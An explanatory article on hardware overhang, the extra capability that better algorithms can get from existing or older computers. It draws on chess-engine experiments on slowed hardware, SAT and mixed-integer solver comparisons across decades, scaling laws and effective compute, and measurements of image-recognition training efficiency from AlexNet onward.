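# Hardware overhang: how much more AI capability better algorithms can get from older hardware

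## What hardware overhang means and how gains on fixed hardware are measured

Hardware overhang, a term from the study of artificial intelligence (AI), is the unused potential of existing computers. A computer bought five years ago performs as many arithmetic operations per second now as it did when it was new. But researchers have since found better algorithms, training methods and training data for AI models, and these let the old computer do things it couldn't do before. How much more it can do remains an open question.

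In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, the world's effective computing power grows when companies buy more hardware, engineers design better hardware, or researchers write better software. A better design improves only the chips made afterwards, while better software raises the output of all the chips already installed. Counting chips is therefore a useful way to forecast AI capability if software gains are small, but a poor one if they are large, because existing data centres could then train or run much stronger systems without any new processors.

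### Several meanings of one phrase

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, used the variant "computing overhang" in an argument about how suddenly machines might overtake people. They imagined that computing power keeps doubling under Moore's law while the algorithms for human-like general intelligence stay out of reach. When programmers find those algorithms, a great deal of cheap computing power is already available. The new AI could be copied until AIs outnumbered people, and the copies might run thousands or millions of times faster than human minds. Bostrom calls the same idea "hardware overhang" in his book *Superintelligence*.

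*Hardware overhang* (2018), a short reference page from AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody develops the software. One such system would then soon become many. The page also describes the opposite case, in which the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so powerful AI stays rare for a while.

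*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the compute that available infrastructure supports from the compute that a given capability requires. Better algorithms reduce the compute required for the same capability. In these terms, an overhang in AI Impacts' sense is a high ratio of available to required compute when the capability first becomes possible. At a ratio of 1,000, existing infrastructure could run roughly 1,000 systems with that capability.

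In the discussion under a post titled *Superintelligence 6*, members of a reading group on Bostrom's book doubted that so much hardware would sit idle. One commenter argued that hardware can partly substitute for good software, so a project with weak algorithms would already be using all the cheap hardware it could get, and the surplus would be gone by the time its AI reached human level. Another participant replied that the ability to use the hardware might come in a single jump if the right algorithm is so unlike its predecessors that it does not work at all until somebody completes it, but conceded that the jump would then need explaining.

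This objection concerns idle machines and doesn't address machines that run inefficient software day and night. LessWrong, a discussion site with many posts on AI risk, covers that case by defining a computing overhang as a situation in which new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. The site illustrates this with figures from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became about 43 million times faster at solving a benchmark problem in production planning. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. Someone who had kept a 1988 computer could have had much of the gain from algorithms, provided the new programs ran on it at all.

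In *Taboo “compute overhang”*, Zach Stein-Perlman criticized the term for having several meanings, reporting that he had asked friends what "hardware overhang" means and got different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, which he considers a useless concept. According to a reply under the post, this is because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so a claim about hardware is meaningful only relative to a stated level of algorithms. Another reader disagreed, arguing that it is intelligible and strategically important to ask whether the field is one or a few easy insights away from building human-level AI with far less compute than today's largest training runs use.

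Stein-Perlman's best candidate for a definition is that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. This definition does not involve software progress. For example, a company that trains its models on a tenth of the chips it could obtain has this kind of overhang. The idea recurs in debates about what would follow a pause in AI development. But he advises avoiding the term or defining it at every use.

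A reader proposed instead to distinguish overhang before and after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as people. There is a pre-AGI overhang if researchers could find an algorithm for AGI before anyone has scaled training runs to the largest size attainable at short notice. Current methods may already suffice with more scaling, or a few discoverable insights may be missing. The post-AGI overhang is the gap in intelligence between the first AGI, whose algorithms will probably be far from optimal, and a better design that uses the same training compute. The reader had first described this as a gap in compute, then corrected it.

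Here, hardware overhang means the gap between what existing hardware does with current software and what it could do with better software. The gap can exist before or after AGI, on busy or idle machines, and buying more chips does not count towards it. Part of Stein-Perlman's difficulty remains, because nobody can measure the whole gap without knowing the best possible software. Researchers can measure how much newer software improves on older software on equal hardware, which gives a lower bound on the overhang that existed when the older software was new. They can only extrapolate how much overhang is left today.

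### Operations, training and inference

AI researchers measure total computation in FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions.

The difference between total operations and speed is essential for an old machine, because its top speed is fixed but its total depends on how long the owner is prepared to run it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which examines possible legal limits on computing, treats the two separately. A government could cap the total operations a developer uses in a given period, or the combined speed of the developer's hardware. A speed cap of 5,000 TFLOP/s (one TFLOP is a trillion FLOP) would allow five of Nvidia's H100 chips or sixteen of the older A100s.

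Developers spend this computation on training and inference. Training compute goes into creating the model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over a large body of data. Inference compute goes into running the finished model whenever someone uses it. Efficiency can improve in one without improving in the other. AI Impacts' definition is about inference, since it concerns how many copies the existing machines can run. The post-AGI gap in the reader's proposal is about training. A post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress, also separates the two: running more AIs on the same chips depends on inference efficiency, but the estimates of software progress that the post surveys concern training.

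### Scaling laws and effective compute

Comparisons between old and new training methods are possible because the quality of a model depends on training compute in a regular way. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its *loss* measures how bad the predictions are. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as compute, parameters or data grow. One common form is

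L(C) = E + A · C⁻ᵅ

Here C is the training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute can remove, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to their experiments. A larger α means a steeper fall. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted curves of this type to small language models, with a floor of 1.9.

The developer also has to divide the compute between a larger model and more training text, because training compute grows roughly with the product of the two. A 2020 scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues favoured larger models. In 2022, the Chinchilla scaling law by Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, so that a hundredfold increase in compute goes into a model ten times as large and ten times as much text. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later work traced the difference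 to errors in the earlier estimates, caused partly by the small size of the models. A developer who switched from the 2020 rule to the 2022 rule could train a better large model on the same hardware, so even a rule for dividing compute counts as software progress.

A better method moves the curve. If it reaches any given loss with a third of the compute that an older method needs, its compute-equivalent gain is 3. Effective compute is the physical compute multiplied by this gain, which is the amount of compute the older method would have needed for the same result. A budget of 10²⁵ FLOP with the better method is therefore equivalent to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the older one.

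About 1,000 H100s have a combined speed of roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that speed, they would complete the example's 10²⁵ FLOP in ten million seconds, or 116 days. Real training runs are slower and would take longer.

| What the owner does | Computation | Time on the machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains with the old methods | 10²⁵ FLOP | 116 days | The old result |
| Matches the old result with the new methods | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 39 days | The old result |
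| Spends the full budget with the new methods | 10²⁵ FLOP | 116 days | What the old methods would reach with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, after 347 days |

### Saving compute and gaining capability

The owner of this machine can finish sooner or end up with a better model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) name these two outcomes in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The *access effect* is the fall in the investment needed to reach a given level of performance, and the *performance effect* is the rise in performance from a given investment. They took both concepts from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* by Tucker and colleagues (2020), which applied them to training data. In that paper, an improved method with a quantity d of data does as well as the old method would with some larger quantity g(d), so g(d) is the data equivalent of effective compute.

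Pilz and colleagues define both effects in terms of money, which complicates applying them to an old machine. A dollar buys more as chips get cheaper, but this helps only people who buy new chips. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz and colleagues also report the trends behind such falls: the performance of AI chips per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for this accuracy every nine months. Over four years those rates come to factors of about 4 and 40. Their product, 160, roughly matches the drop in price by a factor of 200 or more, although the two rates describe longer periods. Somebody still using a machine from 2017 would have benefited only from the factor of 40.

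Most published figures for software progress measure compute saved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate that algorithms become about 3 times as efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. Under the same assumption, an owner of 10,000 H100s would have about nine times the effective compute after two years, though the resulting model would not necessarily be nine times better at anything.

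Under the scaling law, a large gain in efficiency can bring a much smaller improvement in prediction on the same machine. If the gain in efficiency is g, the part of the loss above the floor is multiplied by g⁻ᵅ. With α = 0.05, chosen only for illustration, a threefold gain cuts this part of the loss by about 5 per cent, a ninefold gain by about 10 per cent and a thousandfold gain by about 29 per cent. The thousandfold gain could instead shorten a run of 116 days to less than three hours.

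However, loss is only a proxy for what people want from a model. Pilz and colleagues separate *performance*, a quantitative measure such as loss, from *capabilities*, the problems a model can solve in the real world. Performance improves smoothly, while capabilities may appear abruptly, so a small drop in loss could bring a new skill or no change that a user would notice. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a better algorithm can still reduce the compute needed to train one but can add almost no accuracy.

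Measuring capability takes a different kind of scale. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Their statistical model gives each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and predicts a score of 50 per cent where the two are equal. OpenAI's GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and its successor GPT-5, at a high setting, at 2.65. Ho and colleagues also related these numbers to the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need for the same work. By their fitted formula, GPT-5 can complete tasks about 48 times as long as GPT-4 can. That difference may reflect more hardware as well as better software, so it serves here only as a reference point, not as an estimate of a gain on fixed hardware. Ho and colleagues acknowledge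 that a single number also hides specialisation. Some of Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better on a programming benchmark, and worse on one that involves images, than their overall capability would predict.

The literature covers savings better than gains because savings are easier to measure. To measure a saving, researchers need an old result and a way to reproduce it with less compute. To express the gain from a fixed amount of compute as effective compute, they need to know what the old methods would have achieved with more compute, and often nobody has tried. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example. Data on released models aren't enough to determine what would have happened if OpenAI had used ten times the compute with the techniques of that time. Somebody has to run the experiment or extend the scaling law beyond the data. A single figure for the gain, such as 3, also assumes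 that the new method helps equally at every size of training run, but Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that some of the most important gains grow with scale.

Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, can save compute without raising the highest capability a developer can reach. Epoch AI considers a developer whose largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation can reproduce much of what that model does with far less compute, but it does not let the developer reach higher capabilities with another 10²⁵ FLOP, because the saving depends on the large model that already exists.

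### What a count of FLOP leaves out

Two machines with the same FLOP/s can differ greatly in how much work they get done. *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a paper on the joint development of AI and hardware, criticises the habit of judging chips by narrow figures such as peak FLOP/s or bandwidth, and calls for designs that also account for data movement, data placement in memory and energy use. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, so a machine with less memory cannot hold it all at once, however fast its processors are. Data transfer speed also matters, because a processor's arithmetic units sit idle when numbers arrive slowly from memory or from other chips.

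The gains an older chip can get from better algorithms also depend on the number formats it supports. A computer can store a number in 32 bits, or less precisely in 16 or 8, and many AI calculations tolerate the lower precision. Pilz and colleagues report that specialised features, such as hardware support for low-precision formats, raised the price performance of AI chips by up to a factor of ten on top of the general trend. They class this as a mixture of hardware and software progress, and an older machine may be able to use only part of it. A training method that relies on 8-bit arithmetic runs at full speed on chips with circuits for it. An older chip may have to convert the numbers into a larger format first, which removes much of the advantage.

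Reducing the number of operations (FLOP) needed for training does not always reduce training time by the same factor. Suppose a new method needs a third of the operations but suits the old chip badly, so the chip runs them at half its former rate. Training then takes two thirds as long as before, so the real gain on that machine is a factor of 1.5 instead of 3.

The discrepancy can also favour older hardware. *AI+HW 2035* says that new chips often come out before engineers have fully tuned the software for the previous generation, so the older chips could still do more work than they currently do. If better-tuned software keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy 60 per cent of the time instead of 30, the chip does twice as much training in a day, but each training run still takes the same number of FLOP.

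## New programs on old computers: chess engines and logic solvers

The most direct way to measure hardware overhang is to run a new program on an old computer. Hobbyists have done this with chess programs, whose strength is easy to measure, and computer scientists with programs that solve logic problems. Some also ran old programs on new computers, to compare the gain from software with the gain from hardware.

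### Stockfish 8 and the computers of the 1990s

In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match under tournament conditions. It had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 custom chess chips. Its strength came from this computing power, since its algorithms were simple by today's standards. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the LessWrong user Hippke asked how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with a modern program.

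The usual measure of chess strength is the Elo rating, which is based on a player's results against other rated players. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64 per cent of the game points, and one rated 400 points above, about 91 per cent. Kasparov's rating was about 2850.

A chess program, or engine, chooses its move by examining positions that could arise later in the game. A slower computer examines fewer positions in the same time, so Hippke simulated one on a modern machine by limiting the number of positions the engine searched in each game. The engine was Stockfish 8, one of the strongest without a neural network. It played about 10,000 games against slowed-down versions of itself and, to calibrate the ratings, against older engines.

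Hippke then used old benchmark results to match the search limits to processor speeds in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and matched those speeds to the years such processors came out. Hippke estimated the error at perhaps 20 per cent for the computing power and up to two years for the dates.

On a 2019 computer, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400. Its rating fell below 3000 when the speed dropped from 100,000 MIPS to a few thousand, and reached Kasparov's 2850 at 68 MIPS. Intel's 100 MHz 486 processor, released in 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS. With the right program, an ordinary desktop computer could therefore have played at Kasparov's level three years before Deep Blue did.

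Actual desktop programs took much longer to pass the highest human rating. According to AI Impacts, they first did so in 2006, when the engine Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 in the records of the Swedish Chess Computer Association. Hippke estimated that the gap between Stockfish 8 and the engines of each period was, at its largest, slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

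The gap is smaller for computers as slow as the 386 machines of the late 1980s. Hippke attributed this to very slow machines being unable to do much with any algorithm. Hippke also suspected that little improvement remained for a machine like the 486, and guessed that the total gain would stay below a factor of 1,000.

One weakness is that Hippke slowed the search but did not reduce the memory. Stockfish keeps a table of positions it has already examined, and in these runs the table could take a gigabyte, far more memory than a 486 computer normally had. When a reader raised this, Hippke answered with benchmark results for the next version, Stockfish 9. A modern AMD processor examined about 47 positions per second for each MIPS, and an old Pentium about 20. Converting through MIPS therefore makes the old machine look roughly twice as fast as it is. Hippke considered this a small correction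 to a gap of 100 or more, and thought the shortage of memory would shorten the ten years by less than a year.

Hippke repeated the study in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), with enough detail for others to reproduce it and with measured search speeds instead of MIPS. Hippke started from a public rating list on which Stockfish 8 had 3302 points on a 2.4 GHz processor, with 15 minutes for 40 moves. That is 22.5 seconds and about 17.5 million positions per move. A recent computer examines as many positions in 2.24 seconds, so it needs 90 seconds for 40 moves. Hippke played this version against one with half the time, recorded the loss in Elo points, and kept halving the time.

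| Positions per move | Elo rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3302 |
| 1,092,000 | 3205 |
| 273,000 | 3030 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

The first sixteenfold cut, from 17.5 million positions to 1.1 million, lowers the engine's rating by 97 points. The last one, from 68,000 to 4,300, lowers it by 899. The same proportional cut in computing power therefore weakens the engine much more on a slow machine than on a fast one.

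In this version, Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's level on hardware from 1997 instead of 1994, nine years before contemporary desktop engines did. The date is still rough and may be too late. According to the table, playing at Kasparov's level requires examining around 80,000 positions per move. Hippke lists a 1995 Pentium that examines 6,200 positions per second, so it would need about 13 seconds per move, and players in a classical tournament have around three minutes. Hippke also notes that adapting Stockfish's code to old processors could probably make it faster on them, perhaps by a factor of a few.

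### Better software or software for bigger computers

Programmers write for the computers they have, so a chess engine from 2020 may be better than one from 1995 mainly because it makes good use of a machine thousands of times faster. That kind of progress doesn't help someone with the old machine. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this problem in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) and offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would settle it.

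Christiano proposed two matches between an old engine and a new one. In the first, the tester runs the old engine on hardware from its own time and measures how little computing power the new engine needs to beat it. This shows the improvement at the task programmers built the old engine for. In the second, the tester runs the new engine on new hardware and measures how much computing power the old engine needs to keep up. This result should be larger because it also includes adaptation to bigger computers.

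Hippke compared Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won the world computer chess championship in 1995. A team using Stockfish 8 could have won with about one fiftieth of Fritz's computing power. With the old software on modern hardware, a team could have won while spending less than a thousandth as much on computing. But the old engines could hardly have reached the 2015 level of play on any amount of hardware.

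A factor of 50 over two decades is smaller than Hippke's earlier figure of 100 to 1,000, but it measures only the reduction in computing power needed to play at the old level. Stockfish 8 would play much better than Fritz if it had the whole 1995 machine, and Fritz might need far more than 50 times the computing power to match it, because each further increase in speed improves an engine's play less.

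Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) reversed the earlier experiment by running an old engine on a modern computer. Most 1990s engines cannot communicate with today's testing software, so Hippke chose Rebel 6.0, a leading program of its time that its author had since adapted. Rebel played 1,000 games against the current Stockfish on the same computer and lost them all. This result can't be used to estimate how much stronger Stockfish is, because any sufficiently large gap would produce a score of zero. Hippke could have slowed Stockfish down until Rebel won some games, but that would have repeated the earlier experiment.

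Two versions of Stockfish that were closer in strength gave a usable result. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times the computing power of Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster in the same period, which added 189 Elo points to the older version's rating. The two versions are 379 points apart on a public rating list and 631 apart in the Stockfish team's own tests, where versions play only each other and differences come out too large. Hippke therefore concluded that hardware accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the progress and algorithms for 50 to 70 per cent. The games lasted 30 seconds or less per side, and Hippke only assumed that longer games would give the same answer.

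A gain of 32 in eight years is a doubling every 1.6 years, while the gain of 50 between Fritz and Stockfish 8 (2016) is a doubling every 3.7 years. Some of this difference may come from the adaptation that Christiano had in mind, but the comparisons also cover different periods, and Stockfish began using a neural network between versions 3 and 13.

Other estimates attribute more of the improvement to hardware. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022), a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, attributes 49 to 94 per cent of the improvement in these fields to computing power. It also found that steady gains in performance required exponential growth in computing power, which matches the flat upper part of Hippke's table. This affects how to read the percentages, because if the last few hundred Elo points take enormous amounts of computing power,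 a modest number of points from better software can equal the gain from multiplying computing power by a very large factor.

Silver (2014, *Komodo 8*) staged a match for a chess news site after hearing two strong players claim that engines had improved in the previous ten years only because computers were faster. Komodo 8, then at the top of a rating list, ran on a smartphone, and Deep Shredder 10, a top engine of 2006, ran on a modern desktop. Komodo took about 50 times as long on the phone as on the desktop to search to the same depth, but it still won 5 to 1, with four wins and two draws. Eight years of software improvements had outweighed a fiftyfold difference in hardware, though six games are a small sample and the site sells Komodo. Readers also pointed out that software from 2006 may not use a 2014 processor efficiently, so Shredder's hardware advantage was perhaps less than fiftyfold.

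One reader of Christiano's post doubted that we can learn much about AI in general from chess. The reader argued that chess programs improved through many small tricks accumulated over a long time, and that people study them because the record is long and tidy. In other fields, a single paper may cut the required computing power by a huge factor, or only the hardware may improve for decades. Christiano replied that progress in machine learning also looks like an accumulation of small tricks, and that people who doubt the evidence from one field should examine several.

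### Logic solvers from two decades

Computer scientists have run a similar test on solvers for propositional satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. For example, the formula "(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)" is true if A and C are true and B is false. Three variables have only eight combinations to check, but 300 have about 10⁹⁰, so a solver must rule out most of them without checking each one. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs for errors, among other things.

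Logic solvers of the early 1990s set one variable after another and went back a step when they reached a contradiction. In the late 1990s, programmers added clause learning, in which the solver works out which choices caused a contradiction and adds a condition to the formula so that it doesn't repeat the same combination of choices elsewhere in the search.

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared new solvers on an old computer with old solvers on a new one. Unlike Hippke, they used actual old hardware. From a dozen machines donated by friends and colleagues, they chose the oldest that could hold enough memory for modern solvers, a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999 with 1.5 gigabytes of memory. The new computer, from 2019, had Intel Xeon processors running at up to 3 GHz and 128 gigabytes of memory.

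Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory per problem. The 200 problems came from competitions in 2009 and 2012. Fichte and colleagues excluded an older collection because it was too easy for modern solvers, and newer problems because some were too large for the old machine. The table gives the number of problems solved.

| Solver | On the 1999 computer | On the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
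| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Average of the old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| Solved by at least one old solver | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| Average of the new solvers | 94 | 191 |
| Solved by at least one new solver | 124 | 198 |

On average, software has a small lead. The new solvers solved 94 problems on the old computer, while the old solvers solved 80 on the new one. If a problem counts as solved when any of the three solvers solves it, the two sides tie at 124. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware.

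New software raised the average number of problems solved from 53 to 94 on the 1999 computer, an increase of 41, and from 80 to 191 on the 2019 computer, an increase of 111. Much of the benefit of the new solvers thus appears only on new hardware. Christiano wanted to separate out this kind of adaptation to new hardware in chess. The clearest case is MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition and solved the most problems on the new computer. On the old one, it did worst of the three new solvers and barely better than Grasp from 1996. Fichte and colleagues could not fully explain this, but suspected that its data structures and heavy tuning for modern processors were responsible.

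These counts cannot be turned into a speed-up factor like those for chess, because a solver that takes 901 seconds on a problem gets no credit for it, and an extra problem may be much harder than the ones before it.

Fichte and colleagues did not check whether the solvers' answers were correct, and Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) call the experiment "bogus" for this reason in *The SAT Museum*. They report that zChaff returned "satisfiable" for one problem within a tenth of a second, without making a single decision, while nearly all other solvers found it unsatisfiable. Grasp gave the same wrong answer. Biere and colleagues found further contradictions and say that correcting them would make the new solvers on old hardware look much better than in the published result. If they are right, the experiment underestimates the gain from software.

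Biere and colleagues removed hardware from the comparison in their own project, the SAT Museum. They collected the winning solvers from past competitions, some from their authors' old computers, and repaired the code to work with modern compilers. They then ran every solver on identical machines from 2016, with 5,000 seconds per problem and up to 127 gigabytes of memory. The problems came from six competitions between 2002 and 2022, and the team kept each set separate to see whether newer problems favour newer solvers. The counts below are from *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution*, a talk they gave in the same year.

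| Solver | 2011 problems solved (of 300) | 2022 problems solved (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1997) | 35 | 7 |
| Limmat (2002) | 80 | 49 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 193 | 190 |
| Glucose (2012) | 213 | 201 |
| MapleCOMSPS (2016) | 217 | 237 |
| Kissat (2020) | 242 | 276 |
| Kissat (2022 version) | 249 | 281 |

The museum's machines are now old computers themselves. One bought in 2016 could solve 237 of the 2022 problems with the winning solver of 2016. Six years later, new software let the same machine solve 281, or 19 per cent more. On the 2011 problems the increase was 15 per cent. Earlier progress was much faster, and the number of 2022 problems solved rose from 49 with the 2002 solver to 190 with the 2008 solver. Biere and colleagues observed that improvement is slow in most years, with a jump every three to five years when a new technique is introduced. A jump around 2005, for instance,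 came from programs that simplify the formula before the search begins.

The 2016 computer used for the comparison somewhat favours newer solvers, because it has far more memory than the early solvers were written for. Biere and colleagues also acknowledge an interest in the outcome, since all of them take part in the competitions or organise them. Developers test their solvers on problems from past competitions, which gives a 2022 solver some advantage on the 2011 set. But the pattern is the same on the 2022 set, which that solver had not been tested on beforehand.

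### Solvers for planning problems

The largest figures for software progress come from mathematical programming, which means finding the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest way to supply shops from several warehouses. In linear programming, every quantity can take any value, such as 2.7 tonnes of flour. In mixed-integer programming, some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries, which makes the problem much harder. LessWrong's example of a 43,000-fold gain from algorithms in production planning comes from mathematical programming.

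*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper that relies on mixed-integer solvers, cites an even larger estimate, that better software made these solvers about 780,000 times faster on the same hardware between 1991 and 2015. Hardware became about 570,000 times faster between 1993 and 2015, for a combined speed-up of around 450 billion times.

That multiplication assumes that the software gain is equally large on old and new machines. This assumption failed in the SAT experiment, where the new solvers gained far more on the new computer. A solver from 2015 would probably not be 780,000 times faster on a 1991 computer than the solvers of that time, and the computer might not have enough memory to run it at all.

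Companies released commercial solvers, notably CPLEX and Gurobi, at regular intervals, so researchers could measure progress by running successive versions on one machine. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) gives two cautions about a 21-year series of this kind. The chief executive of Gurobi designed the benchmark and did the analysis, and he had a commercial reason to find rapid progress. The test also stopped any run that reached 30,000 seconds and recorded that as the solving time. Old solvers reached this limit more often, which made them look faster than they were and made the estimate of progress too low.

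Koch and colleagues (2022) independently compared solvers from 2020 with solvers from around 2001 on linear and mixed-integer problems. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), they found that hardware gains had recently stalled, while algorithms continued to advance quickly and made more problems solvable. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), citing Koch and colleagues and a later survey, puts the total speed-up of mixed-integer solvers since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude. That speed-up comes from algorithms and hardware together, so a computer from 2001 would get only part of it. Some of the latest progress in linear programming also depends on graphics processors (GPUs), which such a computer lacks or cannot use for this purpose.

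### Engines with neural networks

Stockfish 8 and the solvers follow rules that programmers wrote, and they don't need expensive training before they can run. Most current AI systems depend on neural networks, which do need such training. Hippke's first study included one neural chess engine, Leela Chess Zero, which judges positions with a trained network. Leela reached a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium under tournament conditions, and Stockfish 8 reached the same rating with about half the computing power. Neural engines can outperform the older type on modern hardware, but Leela lost more strength on slow machines, especially without a GPU. A larger network might not fit into an old computer's memory.

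Later engines use smaller networks and do much better on weak hardware. In Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* (2025), a chess enthusiast who writes as EvilNalu ran Stockfish 17.1 on a Raspberry Pi Zero W, a tiny computer whose processor resembles that of a cheap phone from about 2010. Stockfish examined only 2,200 positions per second but easily beat a version of Fritz that had drawn a match with world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2002, running at about 3.5 million positions per second.

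To find an even match, EvilNalu slowed the Raspberry Pi down, cut its thinking time, and replaced Fritz with Stockfish 1.0, which examined about 1.8 million positions per second and had a rating of roughly 2850. With the equivalent of 50 positions per second, Stockfish 17.1 scored 36 points out of 100. With 100 positions per second it scored 59.5, so it passed the level of the best human players somewhere in between. In the second match, Stockfish 1.0 examined about 18,000 times as many positions per second as Stockfish 17.1. The difference in computing work is smaller, because Stockfish 17.1 does more work on each position. On EvilNalu's machines, it examines about a third as many positions per second as Stockfish 6.

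EvilNalu estimates that a 386 processor from the 1980s could run Stockfish 17.1 at about 350 positions per second, enough for a rating above 3000. The older 286 might be fast enough at 100 positions per second, but it has far too little memory for the engine's neural network. A reader of Christiano's post made the same point about the memory of computers from 1997.

Even with enough memory, a computer of that age could not have produced such an engine in a reasonable time. Hippke notes that creating a neural network takes orders of magnitude more computing power than running it. Stockfish has used a network by default since version 12, so some of the 32-fold advantage of Stockfish 13 over Stockfish 3 comes from training done in advance on modern machines. A reader told Christiano that the Go engine KataGo plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core, even with almost no search,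 and that older engines can't reach this level on large computing clusters. The reader likewise attributed most of the improvement to hardware that made it practical to train large networks.

Christiano had foreseen part of this problem and asked testers to leave out any knowledge that large computers had worked out beforehand, or at least to measure its effect. One example is the database of solved endgames with up to seven pieces, which takes up 140 terabytes and, by Hippke's estimate, adds about 50 Elo points. But some of this knowledge is part of the program itself, even in an engine without a neural network. Stockfish's developers test changes to the code by having the engine play thousands of very fast games against itself. A desktop computer from the 1990s could have run Stockfish 8, but would have taken far longer to play the test games used to develop it.

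## Repeating an old training result with newer methods

Researchers have also measured how newer methods affect training by counting how much computation a newer network needs to match an older network's result.

### Image recognition from 2012 to 2019

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI used AlexNet's performance as their target. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks, sorts ImageNet photographs into categories. When they retrained it, its top five guesses included the correct category for 79.1 per cent of the pictures. They then trained a series of later networks, mostly from public code with standard settings, and noted when each one first matched that accuracy.

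They counted the computation as the operations per image, times the 1.28 million images in one pass through the data, times the number of passes. These are the networks that set a record for efficiency:

| Network | Passes needed | Billion operations per image | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
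| ShuffleNet v1 (2017) | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

GoogLeNet uses more operations per image than AlexNet but learns in far fewer passes through the training data. ShuffleNet needs less computation mainly because it uses fewer operations per image, as its designers left out many of the connections between parts of the network. EfficientNet, whose design came partly from an automated search, needs 1/22 as many passes as AlexNet and half as many operations per image, which together give the factor of 44. At that rate, efficiency doubled every 16 months, though a later statistical study of image recognition found a faster pace.

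The gain depends on training details. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its creators had stopped there, the gain would be a factor of 30 instead of 44. Many of the later networks first matched AlexNet on the 31st pass, when the standard schedule made the adjustments to the parameters ten times smaller. A smoother schedule often improved the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four and hardly changed the final accuracy.

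Hernandez and Brown left out gains from less precise arithmetic and from keeping the chips busier, as well as the computation used to search for a good design. The more important omission, in their view, was the gain from AlexNet itself, which was a large advance. Their count starts after that advance because nobody knows how much computation the methods of 2011 would have needed to reach 79.1 per cent. They guessed that first-time achievements like AlexNet's might be worth another factor of 100 or more.

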